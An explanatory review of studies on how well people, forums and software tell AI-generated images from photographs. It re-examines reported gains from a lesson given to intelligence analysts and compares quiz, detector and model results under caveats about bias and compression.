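In 2024 Matthew Groh, one of the researchers behind the guide, taught its five categories of signs to 32 US government intelligence analysts. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) compared how well the analysts could tell AI-generated images from photographs before and after the lesson. The lesson helped, but by less than the published headline result, and probably more on AI images than on real ones.

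### The lesson and the test

The 30-minute lesson used 32 slides showing 50 AI-generated images and 7 real photographs. Groh told the analysts to look in each picture for evidence of AI and for anything that generators usually can't produce. The second kind of evidence gives a viewer a reason to accept a photograph as real, which a list of faults can't do. The seven photographs had flaws such as compression damage and inconsistent focus, so that the analysts would learn that a flaw doesn't prove AI generation. Groh also warned against relying on any single cue.

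The test used 97 images, 50 of them AI-generated. Nearly all came in matched pairs (a real photograph of a female astronaut might be paired with an AI-generated one), but the analysts saw one image at a time. Portraits, full-length figures, posed groups and candid scenes each made up about a quarter. Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 after it. They made 2,544 judgements in all, spending an average of 27 seconds on each.

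The researchers split the images at random into set A and set B. Some analysts judged set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the rest did the reverse. Every image was therefore judged by both untrained and trained analysts, so its difficulty was the same for both. If everyone had judged the same 40 images twice, they could have remembered them, and if everyone had judged the same 40 new images after the lesson, those might have been easier.

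The swap can't rule out practice as a cause of the improvement, because everyone had already done one batch before starting the second. Dawel and colleagues gave people their face test twice without training and found that practice did not explain the gains their trained participants had made. Practice probably explains only a small part of the analysts' improvement too.

### How much the analysts improved

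Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72%, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 15.4 (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data). They say most of the gain was on real photographs, where accuracy rose 14.2 points (0.7 to 27.7). The gain on AI images was 4 points, and the interval included zero. But the scores of each group, recalculated here from the published coefficients, don't match that account.

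| Images | Set A, untrained → trained | Set B, untrained → trained | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% → 78% | 68% → 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real photographs | 67% → 71% | 61% → 63% | 3 points |
| AI-generated | 78% → 87% | 77% → 84% | 8 points |
| Both images of a pair right | 58% → 64% | 53% → 58% | 5.5 points |

On the same images, trained analysts scored 5 or 6 points higher than untrained ones. The researchers treat 9 points as the effect of the lesson, which is the difference between two groups' gains. Analysts who started with set A went from 72% to 73%, a gain of 1 point, while those who started with set B went from 68% to 78%, a gain of 10. But both groups took the same lesson, so the lesson can't explain why one group gained more.

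The likely explanation is that set A was easier, so one group moved from easier images to harder ones and the other did the opposite. Averaging the two changes cancels the difference in difficulty and leaves the effect of the lesson, 5.5 points. Half the gap between the two changes is the difference in difficulty. The paper reports a trained accuracy of 82%, which Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) repeats, but neither group scored that high.

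The paper's signal detection analysis supports the smaller figure. It averages over both orders, so the difficulty of the sets cancels out. In that analysis, d′, which measures how well a judge tells the two kinds of image apart, rose by 0.36. The analysts also became slightly more willing to say "AI", though that change could be due to chance. The averages in the table give nearly the same result, with the hit rate rising from about 78% to 86%, the false positive rate falling from 36% to 33%, and d′ rising by 0.38. If accuracy had risen by 14 points on real photographs and only 4 on AI images, the analysts would have become less willing to say "AI".

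The lesson worked. The overall gain was 5.5 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 9. The gain was 8 points for AI images (about 3 to 13) and 3 points for real photographs (about −4 to 10). The evidence that the analysts caught more AI images is fairly good, but it is unclear whether they mistook fewer photographs for AI images. Kamali and colleagues stress the opposite. They have published their data and code, so anyone can rerun the comparison.

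An analyst who called everything AI would get half the images right but none of the pairs, so the rise in correct pairs shows that the analysts did more than lower their threshold for calling an image AI.

### Portraits, and analysts with no experience

The most striking figure in the paper, a gain of 39.8 points on portraits, comes from the same subtraction. No other type of picture showed a significant change. Untrained analysts judged 69.3% of portraits correctly, so a real gain of that size would have taken them to 109%. Most of the 39.8 points must come from set A having easier portraits than set B.

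Training may still have helped most with portraits. The researchers ranked the images by how much better trained analysts did on them than untrained ones, which is a fair comparison, and portraits clustered near the top. Kamali and colleagues suggest that the analysts had been relying on hands and body proportions, which a close-up mostly hides. The lesson taught them to look for waxy skin and excessive detail too, which are easy to see when a face fills the frame. Their explanation is plausible, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

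After the lesson, 65 images became easier and 32 became harder, so the average gain doesn't depend on a few easy cases. Five of the test images, which account for about 5% of the judgements, had also appeared on the slides. Even if every trained analyst had got them right from memory, that would explain only about 1.5 points of the 5.5-point gain.

Analysts with no background in digital forensics started at 62.7% and gained 9.2 points. The other two groups both started at around 74%. Those with less than a year's experience gained 5.4 points, and those with more than a year gained 2.0. This may mean that the lesson mostly teaches beginners what experienced analysts already know. However, each group had only about ten people, and the analysts who used generative AI most often gained more (7.2 points) than those who rarely used it (2.9).

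### What the analysts wrote

The analysts could use an optional box to explain why they thought an image was AI-generated, and 24 of them left 365 comments. Early comments tended to name a body part, such as "fingers", or to say that "something looks off". After the lesson, one analyst wrote that "chair seats don't levitate, usually", and another objected to a door that opened onto empty space. The share of comments that named a concrete cue rose from 33% to 42%.

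The mix of cues the analysts mentioned also changed. Anatomy fell from 58% of comments to 44%, while faulty objects and lettering rose from 30% to 39% and style from 13% to 20%. Shadows, reflections and other physics fell from 20% to 7%, although Groh had taught them. Only for physics did the before and after intervals not overlap.

The comments are weak evidence of how any one analyst's thinking changed. Claude, a language model, sorted them into categories. Only 115 comments came after the lesson, and only 11 analysts commented both before and after. Analysts were asked for reasons only when they suspected AI, so the comments don't show how anyone decided that a photograph was real.

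### More AI images caught, more photographs accused

Earlier studies often found that after training, people caught more AI images but also mistook more real ones for AI. *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, by Chen, Seo and colleagues, had 237 members of the public judge faces before training, after one lesson and after a second. One group learned about artifacts such as odd earrings and blurred backgrounds, another looked at real faces alongside an AI face of the same apparent race or gender, and a third did both. After the first lesson, the share of AI faces caught rose from 52% to 71%, while accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 59%. After the second lesson, accuracy on real faces fell to 57%.

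In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) recruited 1,200 Americans and compared five kinds of brief online training with none, using the same five categories as Groh. Written tips raised the share of AI images caught from 61% to 69%, and the same tips with an example image for each raised it to 74%. A timed game of finding the fault, ten practice rounds with feedback, and a short explanation of how generators work made no significant difference. When the team repeated the study with 600 new people, the game also raised the share caught.

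The table compares these results with the analysts'. For the online lessons, the left-hand figure comes from people with no training. The changes in d′ for Chen and colleagues and for Geissler and colleagues are rough estimates from the average rates.

| Training | AI images caught | Real images called AI | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' lesson | 78% → 86% | 36% → 33% | +0.36 |
| Chen and colleagues, first lesson | 52% → 71% | 36% → 41% | +0.39 |
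| Geissler and colleagues, illustrated tips | 61% → 74% | 16% → 20% | +0.21 |
| Illustrated tips, repeat study | 68% → 81% | 17% → 17% | +0.39 |
| Game, repeat study | 68% → 78% | 17% → 25% | −0.02 |

The game in the repeat study is the clearest case of training that only made people more suspicious. Players caught 9 percentage points more of the AI images than untrained people, but they also wrongly flagged 8.5 points more of the photographs. So they were no better at telling the two apart, although a test with only AI images would have shown an improvement. If a tenth of the pictures they saw were AI-generated, 26% of their flags would be correct, compared with 31% for people who had never played.

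In Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, people did get better at telling the faces apart, by about as much as the analysts did. They also became more likely to answer "AI", which they did for 44% of faces before the lesson and 56% after it. Half of the faces were AI-generated.

Geissler and colleagues' main study doesn't settle whether training made people more sceptical of real images, though they conclude that it didn't. Their test of whether any change was smaller than 5 points was inconclusive for every kind of training. For the illustrated tips, the interval ran from about 1 point better on real photographs to 9 points worse. The repeat study is more reassuring about the tips, since trained and untrained people did equally well on real photographs.

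### Why some lessons only raise suspicion

Teaching people to spot artifacts gives them new reasons to call an image AI-generated but few reasons to call it real. Groh told Kellogg Insight that a viewer can be confident once an artifact turns up, whereas a real image "is something that has the absence of artifacts". Anyone who searches a real photograph for long enough will find a strange shadow or a smeared ear. Unless the lesson also shows how often these flaws occur in real photographs, people are likely to mistake more real photographs for AI images.

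Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The people who learned only about artifacts never saw a face labelled as real during training, and their accuracy on real faces fell from 59% to 54% between the first and second lessons, while it barely changed in the two groups that saw real faces. The decline was steepest among those in the artifact-only group who had done best before training, whose accuracy on real faces fell from 76% to 62% and then to 54%. Some decline was to be expected, since the researchers had picked these people for their high first scores, which were probably partly luck, but the best performers in the other two groups still scored about 70% at the end.

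Groh's lesson had only seven real photographs and 50 AI images, so an even balance between the two can't explain why it worked. More likely, it helped that the photographs had flaws, which Groh discussed as flaws. Kamali and colleagues also point to the greater number of examples. Groh's 50 AI images came from three generators, while Geissler and colleagues used only five images, four of them from a single generator. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters.

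The analysts also had less to gain from becoming more suspicious. Before the lesson they already called about 57% of the images AI, although only about half were, and afterwards they called 59% AI. Untrained people in the studies by Chen and by Geissler instead accepted too many AI images as real. Some extra suspicion corrected that error, but too much would lead them to call too many real images AI.

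One kind of test shows viewers two faces and asks which one is AI-generated, so being more suspicious of every face doesn't improve their score. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used this test to measure the effect of a five-minute lesson on artifacts. Untrained people of ordinary ability picked the right face 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and trained ones 48%. Among "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, the figures were 54% and 64%. The lesson improved discrimination, but it only brought ordinary viewers up to about chance.

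Written advice alone has had mixed results. According to Gray and colleagues, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg found in 2023 that advice about rendering faults, with or without reminders, produced no significant improvement on AI-generated faces. Geissler and colleagues' written tips did help, but their images were mostly more varied than faces and included everyday scenes, which have more faults for tips to help people find.

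### Lessons on overall impressions

Untrained people are often more likely to think a face is real when it comes from StyleGAN, the older kind of generator, than when it is an actual photograph. Miller and colleagues asked people to rate faces for qualities such as proportion. A computer program given only those ratings sorted the faces into real and generated with 94% accuracy, according to a University of Southampton project overview. People could see the useful differences but interpreted them backwards, taking good proportions as a sign that a face was real.

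This makes it unusually easy to teach people to spot AI-generated faces. Dawel and colleagues drew people's attention to six qualities, such as symmetry and memorability, without telling them how to use them. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not trained on. Their average accuracy nearly doubled, which was possible only because they had started at or below the level of guessing. They also became better at knowing when they were right. According to MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, a Canadian team repeated the training in under an hour with new people, who improved as much and also became faster.

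Researchers at Southampton built a similar lesson, called DISCERN-AI, that takes 15 to 20 minutes. It teaches people which impressions mislead them, which they overlook, and which to ignore because they don't help either way, such as smooth skin and smiles. The researchers planned to mix real and AI faces and correct each guess, so learners would practise saying "real" as well as "AI". *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people, in which trained people consistently did better than chance and untrained people did worse. With training, people caught more AI faces and mistook fewer real ones for AI, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026).

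These are the best results for training so far, partly because people started with a backwards rule, and correcting it helps them judge both AI and real faces. The analysts had no such rule to correct. They began well above chance, on varied scenes from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, so they had less to gain.

### How long it lasts and how far it carries

Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts right after the lesson but not later. Other studies suggest some of the benefit could last for weeks. In Geissler and colleagues' main study, people who had seen the illustrated tips still caught more AI images than untrained people two weeks later (68% against 64%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the repeat study, the difference was larger (78% against 69%) and significant. DISCERN-AI still worked after 20 days.

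Training on one generator's images also helps people spot images from closely related generators. Chen and colleagues trained people on StyleGAN3 faces and tested them on StyleGAN2 faces as well. Before training, people labeled about 36% of StyleGAN2 faces as AI and the same share of real faces, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Afterwards, they labeled about 59% of StyleGAN2 faces as AI, but also 41% of real faces. The analysts' images came from generators available by 2024, and nobody has tested whether the same half-hour of training would help with the images people see now.

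The analysts' gain would also matter less outside a test in which half of the images are AI-generated. If a tenth of the images in a feed were AI-generated, and the analysts had the same average hit and false positive rates, they would have been right about 19% of the images they called AI-generated before the lesson and 22% after it. If their false positive rate had fallen by 14 points, as Kamali and colleagues report, that share would have risen to around a third.

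## How well the public does in real-or-AI quizzes

The analysts in Groh's experiment judged about 70% of images correctly before their lesson. Average scores for members of the public, who have had no lesson, range from about 50% to 85%. *Human vs. AI* (2024) cites earlier studies with averages between 49% and 61%, and newer studies have widened that range. Four online quizzes show why the averages differ. Each showed one picture at a time and asked whether it was real or AI-generated.

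Players of Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz got 62% right. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers that more than 12,500 people gave in early August 2024. Each game showed 15 pictures, drawn at random from about 350 real and 700 AI-generated ones. The team included both easy and hard pictures rather than picking the most deceptive.

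For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues collected about 540,000 answers from 37,568 people on a public website during the study's main phase in 2024. The site showed 149 photographs and 450 AI images, all of people, and gave the right answer after each guess. The researchers had made over 3,000 AI images and kept those that didn't look fake at first glance. Players correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs. These averages leave out 72 images that more than 90% of players got right, so the full set was somewhat easier.

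To make the test in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* hard, Pavão (2025) took photographs of men and women from a large web collection and used their captions as prompts for Midjourney v7. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result. The 165 players, who judged 20 of the 120 pictures in each round, averaged 54% correct.

The highest score, an average of 85%, comes from a quiz about faces alone. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 adults between August 2025 and January 2026. They started with 70 portraits posted on the photo-sharing site Flickr. ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each wrote a prompt describing every portrait and generated a new picture from it. Each person judged ten real and ten AI portraits after four practice pictures. An August 2026 reanalysis of the public data by Kim, Kim and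 colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, found nearly equal accuracy on real portraits (85.7%) and AI ones (84.7%).

The d′ values below are rough estimates from the average rates. Microsoft's false positive rate is worked out from the published totals.

| Quiz | AI images caught | Real images called AI | Accuracy | d′ |
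|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | 52% | 44% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Roca and colleagues | 63% | about 40% | 62% | 0.6 |
| Kamali and colleagues | 76% | 26% | 75% | 1.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | 85% | 14% | 85% | 2.1 |

The mix of real and AI images explains almost none of this spread. In every quiz, people did about equally well on both kinds, so a different mix would hardly have changed their scores. The website experiment did not balance the two kinds in its first months, but leaving out those months made no significant difference. The mix does matter when judging how good a score is, though. About two thirds of the images Microsoft's players saw were AI-generated, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 68% and beaten the average player.

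### Which pictures are in the test

The choice of pictures probably matters most. Kamali and colleagues tested this by taking 39 of their hand-picked AI images and having the same generators make at least 11 more from each prompt. They put all 482 new images on the website without choosing among them. The hand-picked images were harder to spot than about 84% of the new ones. Only 37% of players spotted one hand-picked portrait from Stable Diffusion, while accuracy on 12 new versions of it ranged from 42% to 83%.

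Selection made the most difference among the most convincing fakes. When 30% to 50% of players had spotted the original, accuracy on the new versions was 31 points higher. When over 80% had spotted it, accuracy was 4 points higher. Some of this difference is inevitable because an image that fools unusually many people is likely to be a lucky result from its prompt. But deceivers can also keep their lucky results and delete the rest.

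The type of scene matters less than is often assumed. On the same website, players caught 73% of AI portraits, 77% of full-length figures, 76% of posed groups and 73% of candid groups. The researchers conclude that accuracy rises with the complexity of the scene, but candid groups, the most complex type, were about as hard as portraits. The true gap between portraits and groups may be larger, because the excluded easy images probably included many group pictures with obvious faults. Among portraits, 16% were in the hardest tenth of images, compared with 3% of posed groups.

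Microsoft's players did best on pictures of people. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) gives their accuracy as 65% for faces and 59% for landscapes. This is compatible with the website experiment, because every picture in that experiment contained a person. A landscape has no hands or faces to check, and few viewers know what a particular hillside should look like.

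Only three pictures in Microsoft's quiz had a success rate under 20%, and all three were real photographs. The hardest, which 12.6% of players judged correctly, shows US troops in Afghanistan in unusual light, with helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter. Players also did worse than chance on faces from an older kind of generator trained on amateur pictures. Roca and colleagues suggest that people have come to associate AI with a polished, studio-like look. Judging by that look leads to mistakes on dramatic real photographs and on fakes that look like snapshots.

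The same rule may explain the 85% in the portrait quiz. Its real pictures came from Flickr, where many people post ordinary snapshots, and its AI pictures came straight from two mainstream generators, with no mention of hand-picking. Pavão used web photographs filtered for quality and the most natural of several AI attempts, so polish would have been a much weaker clue to which pictures were AI-generated. This is an inference, since nobody has tested the same people on both sets.

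### Generators, viewers and time

The portrait quiz allows a direct comparison of generators, because the same people judged pictures based on the same 70 faces. They caught 88.9% of the Imagen 3 portraits and 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o ones. Images from newer generators can be much harder to spot. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people the kind of photographs that turn up in consumer disputes, such as spoiled food and dented cars, together with AI versions from six generators. Overall accuracy was 64.8%, but on the two strongest generators, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Flux 2 Max, it was 48.5% and 51.0%, no better than guessing.

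Age made an even bigger difference in the portrait quiz:

| Age group | Number of people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% |
| 30s | 534 | 87.7% |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% |

Nearly four in five participants were under 40, and they had found the quiz through social media and online communities. If each age group counted equally, the average would drop from 85% to about 79%. People on computers scored 3.7 points higher than people on phones, and accuracy fell faster with age among phone users. But people in their 60s did better on these portraits than Pavão's players did on theirs, so age alone can't explain the gap between the two quizzes.

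Experience has a weaker effect. People who said they often saw AI content scored somewhat higher in the portrait quiz, but the earlier studies that *Human vs. AI* cites found no significant effect. Pavão's players improved only slightly over repeated rounds. Practice with explanations helps more, as the analysts' lesson showed.

The website experiment randomly gave people 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or unlimited time, to look at images. With one second, they correctly identified 72% of both AI images and photographs. With five seconds, they identified 77% of both. Beyond that, accuracy on photographs stopped rising, while accuracy on AI images reached 82% at 20 seconds. Extra time helped most on images with faulty objects, where accuracy rose 18 points between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11 points for images with anatomical or stylistic faults.

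Viewing time doesn't explain why the quiz results differ, however. People in the portrait quiz took about three seconds per AI picture and scored 85%, while Pavão's players took 7.3 seconds and scored 54%. Extra time helps only if the picture contains visible signs of AI generation.

### The cues people say they used

After the portrait quiz, participants ticked the cues they had relied on. A fault in the form marked nearly every box for 202 of them. Among the rest, 64% ticked a painting-like or artificial look, 60.5% skin or fabric texture, and 35% the eyes and other facial details.

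Kim and colleagues then checked which cues went with higher scores among people of the same age, sex and device type. Of the nine visual cues, only texture did. People who ticked it scored 3.8 points higher, which is less than one extra correct answer in a round of 20. People who ticked eyes or abnormal text scored lower. A painting-like look, the most popular cue, had no clear link with accuracy. The original analysis had found a link among phone users, but Kim and colleagues report that it appears significant only when the faulty forms are left in without correction.

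These results don't show that looking at the eyes makes people worse, because participants ticked the boxes only once, at the end, and nobody knows which cue they used on which picture. People who were struggling may have looked at the eyes because nothing else stood out. Texture is the better cue for portraits of this kind, though its small effect suggests that people who tick "texture" may be noticing quite different things.

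People also tend to look for faults in anatomy more than in objects. Players in the website experiment left 34,675 comments explaining why a picture looked AI-generated. GPT-3.5, a language model, classified 61% of them as mentioning anatomy and only 21% as mentioning objects that could not work. When the researchers examined the 218 AI images that fewer than 80% of players had identified, they found faulty objects in 59% and anatomical faults in 51%. Players were probably missing evidence in the objects around the people.

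Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, saw the same habit when they asked 100 people to mark the suspicious spots in 52 AI images. When participants marked a person, they chose the face or hands most of the time. If the person was a recognisable celebrity, they focused even more on the face and less on the background.

### How much confidence is worth

Before they saw their scores, participants in the portrait quiz also rated their confidence in detecting AI images on a five-point scale. More confident participants tended to score higher, with a Spearman correlation of 0.379 between confidence and accuracy. This correlation is 1 if ranking people by confidence and by accuracy gives the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

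A correlation of 0.379 means that confident people do better on average, with many exceptions. If confidence and accuracy both followed bell curves, the more confident of two randomly chosen people would also be the more accurate about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of that advantage comes from age, because older participants were both less confident and less accurate.

The correlation also compares people rather than pictures, so it doesn't show whether a picture that feels obviously fake is more likely to be fake than one that feels doubtful. To test that, researchers would have to collect a confidence rating after every picture and compare each person's sure answers with their unsure ones.

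### From a quiz to a feed

Everyone who took these quizzes knew that some of the pictures were fake. Just being asked seems to make people suspicious, since players in the website experiment began by calling 63% of images AI and became less suspicious after a few answers. Someone scrolling a feed isn't asked. Quiz scores are therefore some evidence of how well people can judge a picture once they wonder whether it is real, but very little evidence of how often they would wonder.

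Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose people scrolling a feed have the same d′ as in the quiz but are much less ready to say "AI", and so suspect only 2% of real photographs. The 2% is an invented figure, but it is surely closer to ordinary browsing than the 14% to 44% that people suspected in the quizzes. People as skilled as those in the portrait quiz would then catch about 51% of AI images instead of 85%. Players in the website experiment who had one second per image would catch 19% instead of 72%, and Pavão's players would catch only 3%.

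Pavão points out that people often look at online pictures for a fraction of a second, and many look on a phone. But a feed also shows who posted a picture, what they wrote about it and how others replied, all of which the quizzes removed. Suspicious comments can help someone who would have noticed nothing alone. None of the four studies tested unwarned viewers, so it is unknown how much accuracy drops without a warning, but a good quiz score is no reason to expect that a person will notice fakes while scrolling.

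### Software on the same pictures

The two main kinds of software for judging pictures are specialised detectors, which learn from large sets of labelled real and AI images, and vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. Many of the models behind chatbots are vision-language models. Kim and colleagues showed 19 of these models the same four labelled practice pictures that people had seen, then tested them on 198 of the portraits people had judged. In June 2026 the best of them only matched adults in their 20s and 30s. A month later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, above every human age group.

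The table compares some of the models with the human participants. The last column shows how often an "AI" verdict would be right if a tenth of the portraits were AI-generated.

| Judge | AI portraits caught | Real portraits called AI | "AI" calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 14% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 1.5% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 23% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 68% | 14% |
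| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 1.5% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the advantage in the last column because it called only one of 66 real portraits AI, but with so few portraits, its actual false positive rate could easily be several times higher. Claude Fable 5 had a higher d′ than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it called far too many real portraits AI. People of all ages showed little bias toward answering "real" or "AI", whereas many models strongly favored one answer.

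The models were also inconsistent. About a quarter of their answers changed at least once when the test was repeated several times with different practice pictures, partly because some models vary from run to run anyway. The reasons they gave were little help. Answers that cited over-smooth skin were 24 points more accurate than average on AI portraits and 78 points less accurate on real ones, because the models mostly cited smooth skin whenever they answered "AI", whether or not that was correct.

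Success on portraits is also a poor guide to performance on other pictures. Tan and colleagues tested four vision-language models on their images of damaged goods and similar scenes. The models never labeled a real photograph as AI-generated, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from Gemini 3 Pro Image. One of the four, Qwen3-VL-235B, had scored 87% on the portraits. The AI-generated evidence images came from newer generators than the portraits did and mostly showed objects, and either difference could have caused the drop.

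If a model never flags real photographs, its flags are useful, but the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that a picture is real. Tan and colleagues also found that the four models tended to make the same errors, while people's errors were largely unrelated to the models'. A person and a model together therefore provide more independent evidence than two models do.

### Compressed and resized copies

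Specialised detectors can do better than people on unaltered files. Microsoft's own detector was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI images, according to Roca and colleagues. But platforms often re-save pictures as JPEGs, which shrinks the files by discarding fine detail that many detectors depend on. *TrueFake* reports that Telegram saves pictures at a JPEG quality of 85 out of 100, while Facebook varies the setting from picture to picture and alters pictures more.

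*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on increasingly compressed images. GAPL, one of the strongest, was right 91% of the time at quality 100, 86% at quality 70 and 75% at quality 30. CuRe, the detector that the paper introduces, fell only from 93% to 90%. One upload to Telegram would probably lower GAPL's accuracy by a few points, and repeated saving could lower it further.

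The best detector varies from test to test, and papers that introduce a detector tend to report good results for it. PRL, the new detector in *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), had the highest average over 14 kinds of image damage, at 92.1%. It did worse than two other detectors when the images were shrunk to half size or compressed below quality 80, which is common on the web. Results also vary by generator. In *DailyBench* (2026), a detector that handled compression well was right 74% of the time on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 at quality 50, compared with 85% on images from Z-Image.

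Detectors sometimes score well on unaltered files because of the file format. In the test set of *TextRich* (2026), the AI images, made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, are PNG files, which lose no detail, while some of the real images are JPEGs. The best detector's hit rate fell almost to zero when the AI images were compressed. It may have partly learned to tell PNGs from JPEGs, which wouldn't help on a platform that converts every image to JPEG.

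Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested more realistic conditions by sending 20,000 images through services such as WhatsApp, Facebook and X two to six times each. They also copied the images by printing them or showing them on a screen or projector, then scanning or photographing the result. The strongest of 17 detectors caught 94% of the original AI images, 93% after forwarding and 64% after copying. Another, DIRE, caught 90% both before and after forwarding but only 1.4% of the copies, because it labelled nearly every copy real. People also did worse on the altered images, though their accuracy improved significantly after they saw a few labelled examples.

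Anyone who runs a detector should start from the earliest and largest copy of the picture they can find. A result of "real" on a photograph of a screen may mean only that the copying destroyed the traces the detector uses.

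## A Reddit forum that judges pictures together

The quiz players judged pictures alone, but people can also ask others about a doubtful picture. On the Reddit forum (or "subreddit") r/RealOrAI, members post pictures, videos and sound clips, and other members say whether each one is real or AI-generated. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, compared the forum's collective verdicts with the true answers for 285 items. The forum got 72% of them right, but it judged a third of the real items to be AI-generated.

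### How the forum works

Members mark a post HELP if they don't know whether the item is real, or GUESS if they know and want to test the others. Those who post a GUESS must keep the answer out of the discussion. Twelve hours later, a program called RealOrAI-Bot messages the poster for the answer and then publishes it. The bot also publishes a score for the forum's opinion, from 0 (everyone thinks the item is real) to 1 (everyone thinks it is AI). Commenters therefore give their verdicts before they can see either.

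Members have to explain a verdict of "AI" but not a verdict of "real." This rule has given researchers thousands of written reasons to study. It probably also makes the comments that give reasons lean further towards "AI" than members' judgments do overall.

The forum dates from 2022 but stayed small until the bot was introduced in May 2025, so Elmas analysed only the period from then until April 2026. Members made 898 GUESS posts in that time, but under a third were usable because posters gave the bot an answer for only 329, and some of those had too few comments for a score. Elmas had to rely on the posters' answers, so a few may be wrong.

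A bigger problem is that people who set the puzzles choose photographs that seem fake or fakes that seem real. The forum's error rates are therefore a poor guide to how well its members would judge ordinary pictures in a feed.

### How often the forum was right

Elmas counted a score above one half as a verdict of "AI". Some of the counts below are calculated from the published rates. "Photographs" are images that the submitter labelled as photos, whether or not they were taken with a camera.

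| Type of item | Items | AI items called AI | Real items called AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 179 | 58 of 74 (78%) | 34 of 105 (32%) | 72% |
| Videos | 44 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 75% |
| Digital art | 38 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 5 of 23 (22%) | 76% |
| No type given | 24 | 8 of 9 (89%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 63% |
| All | 285 | 95 of 119 (80%) | 55 of 166 (33%) | 72% |

The forum did better than someone who answered "real" every time, who would have scored 58%. It wrongly called 55 real items AI-generated and missed 24 that were. Most of the wrongly accused items were photographs, but only because photographs made up most of the items. The forum accused 32% of the real photographs, about the same as its rate for all real items. Leaving out the videos and the posts of no stated type hardly changes its accuracy, which is then 73%.

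Elmas compares the 72% with the 62% that Microsoft's players scored in their quiz, and suggests that a community that discusses items does better than people who guess alone. The comparison is weak because the items were different. The forum's d′ is about 1.3, the same as that of players in the 2024 website experiment, who judged alone.

When the forum judged an item to be AI-generated, it was right 63% of the time, in a collection where 42% of the items were AI-generated. If only 10% of the items had been AI-generated, the same error rates would make its "AI" verdicts right 21% of the time.

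The score is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. A randomly chosen AI item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one about 80% of the time. A cautious reader could therefore ignore any score only a little above one half. Elmas doesn't report how many false alarms a stricter cut-off would remove.

### Growing suspicion

Over the eleven months, the forum became more likely to call items AI-generated. The odds that it would wrongly call a real item AI-generated rose by about 16% a month. If nothing had changed, a trend that strong would appear less than once in a hundred times (p = 0.007). The odds that it would correctly identify an AI-generated item rose by about 14% a month, though the evidence for this rise is weaker (p = 0.056).

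Applied to the forum's average rates, those trends imply that it accused roughly 18% of real items at the start of the period and 53% at the end, while the share of AI items it caught rose from about 66% to 89%. This calculation is rough because it assumes the posts were spread evenly over the period. On these figures d′ hardly changed, going from about 1.3 to 1.2, so the forum had become quicker to suspect items but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

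Elmas writes in the paper's introduction that accuracy declined, but the analysis found no significant change (p = 0.22). The rough calculation above gives a fall from about 75% to 65%. With only 285 items, a fall of that size could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether accuracy declined.

Elmas lists better generators, changing habits on the forum and a different mix of items as possible causes, but can't separate them. Better generators alone would have made AI items harder to catch, yet the forum caught more of them. If generators are responsible, the more likely reason is that members have seen so many convincing fakes that they no longer trust a convincing photograph. Kim and Kim similarly suggest that people adjust their expectations of what AI pictures look like as they see more of them.

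An early version of *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), a study of written advice by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, shows the same trade-off. People given more intensive advice caught more fake faces but also mistook more real faces for fakes, and overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The forum's members have had no formal lessons, but they read other people's advice about signs of AI every day.

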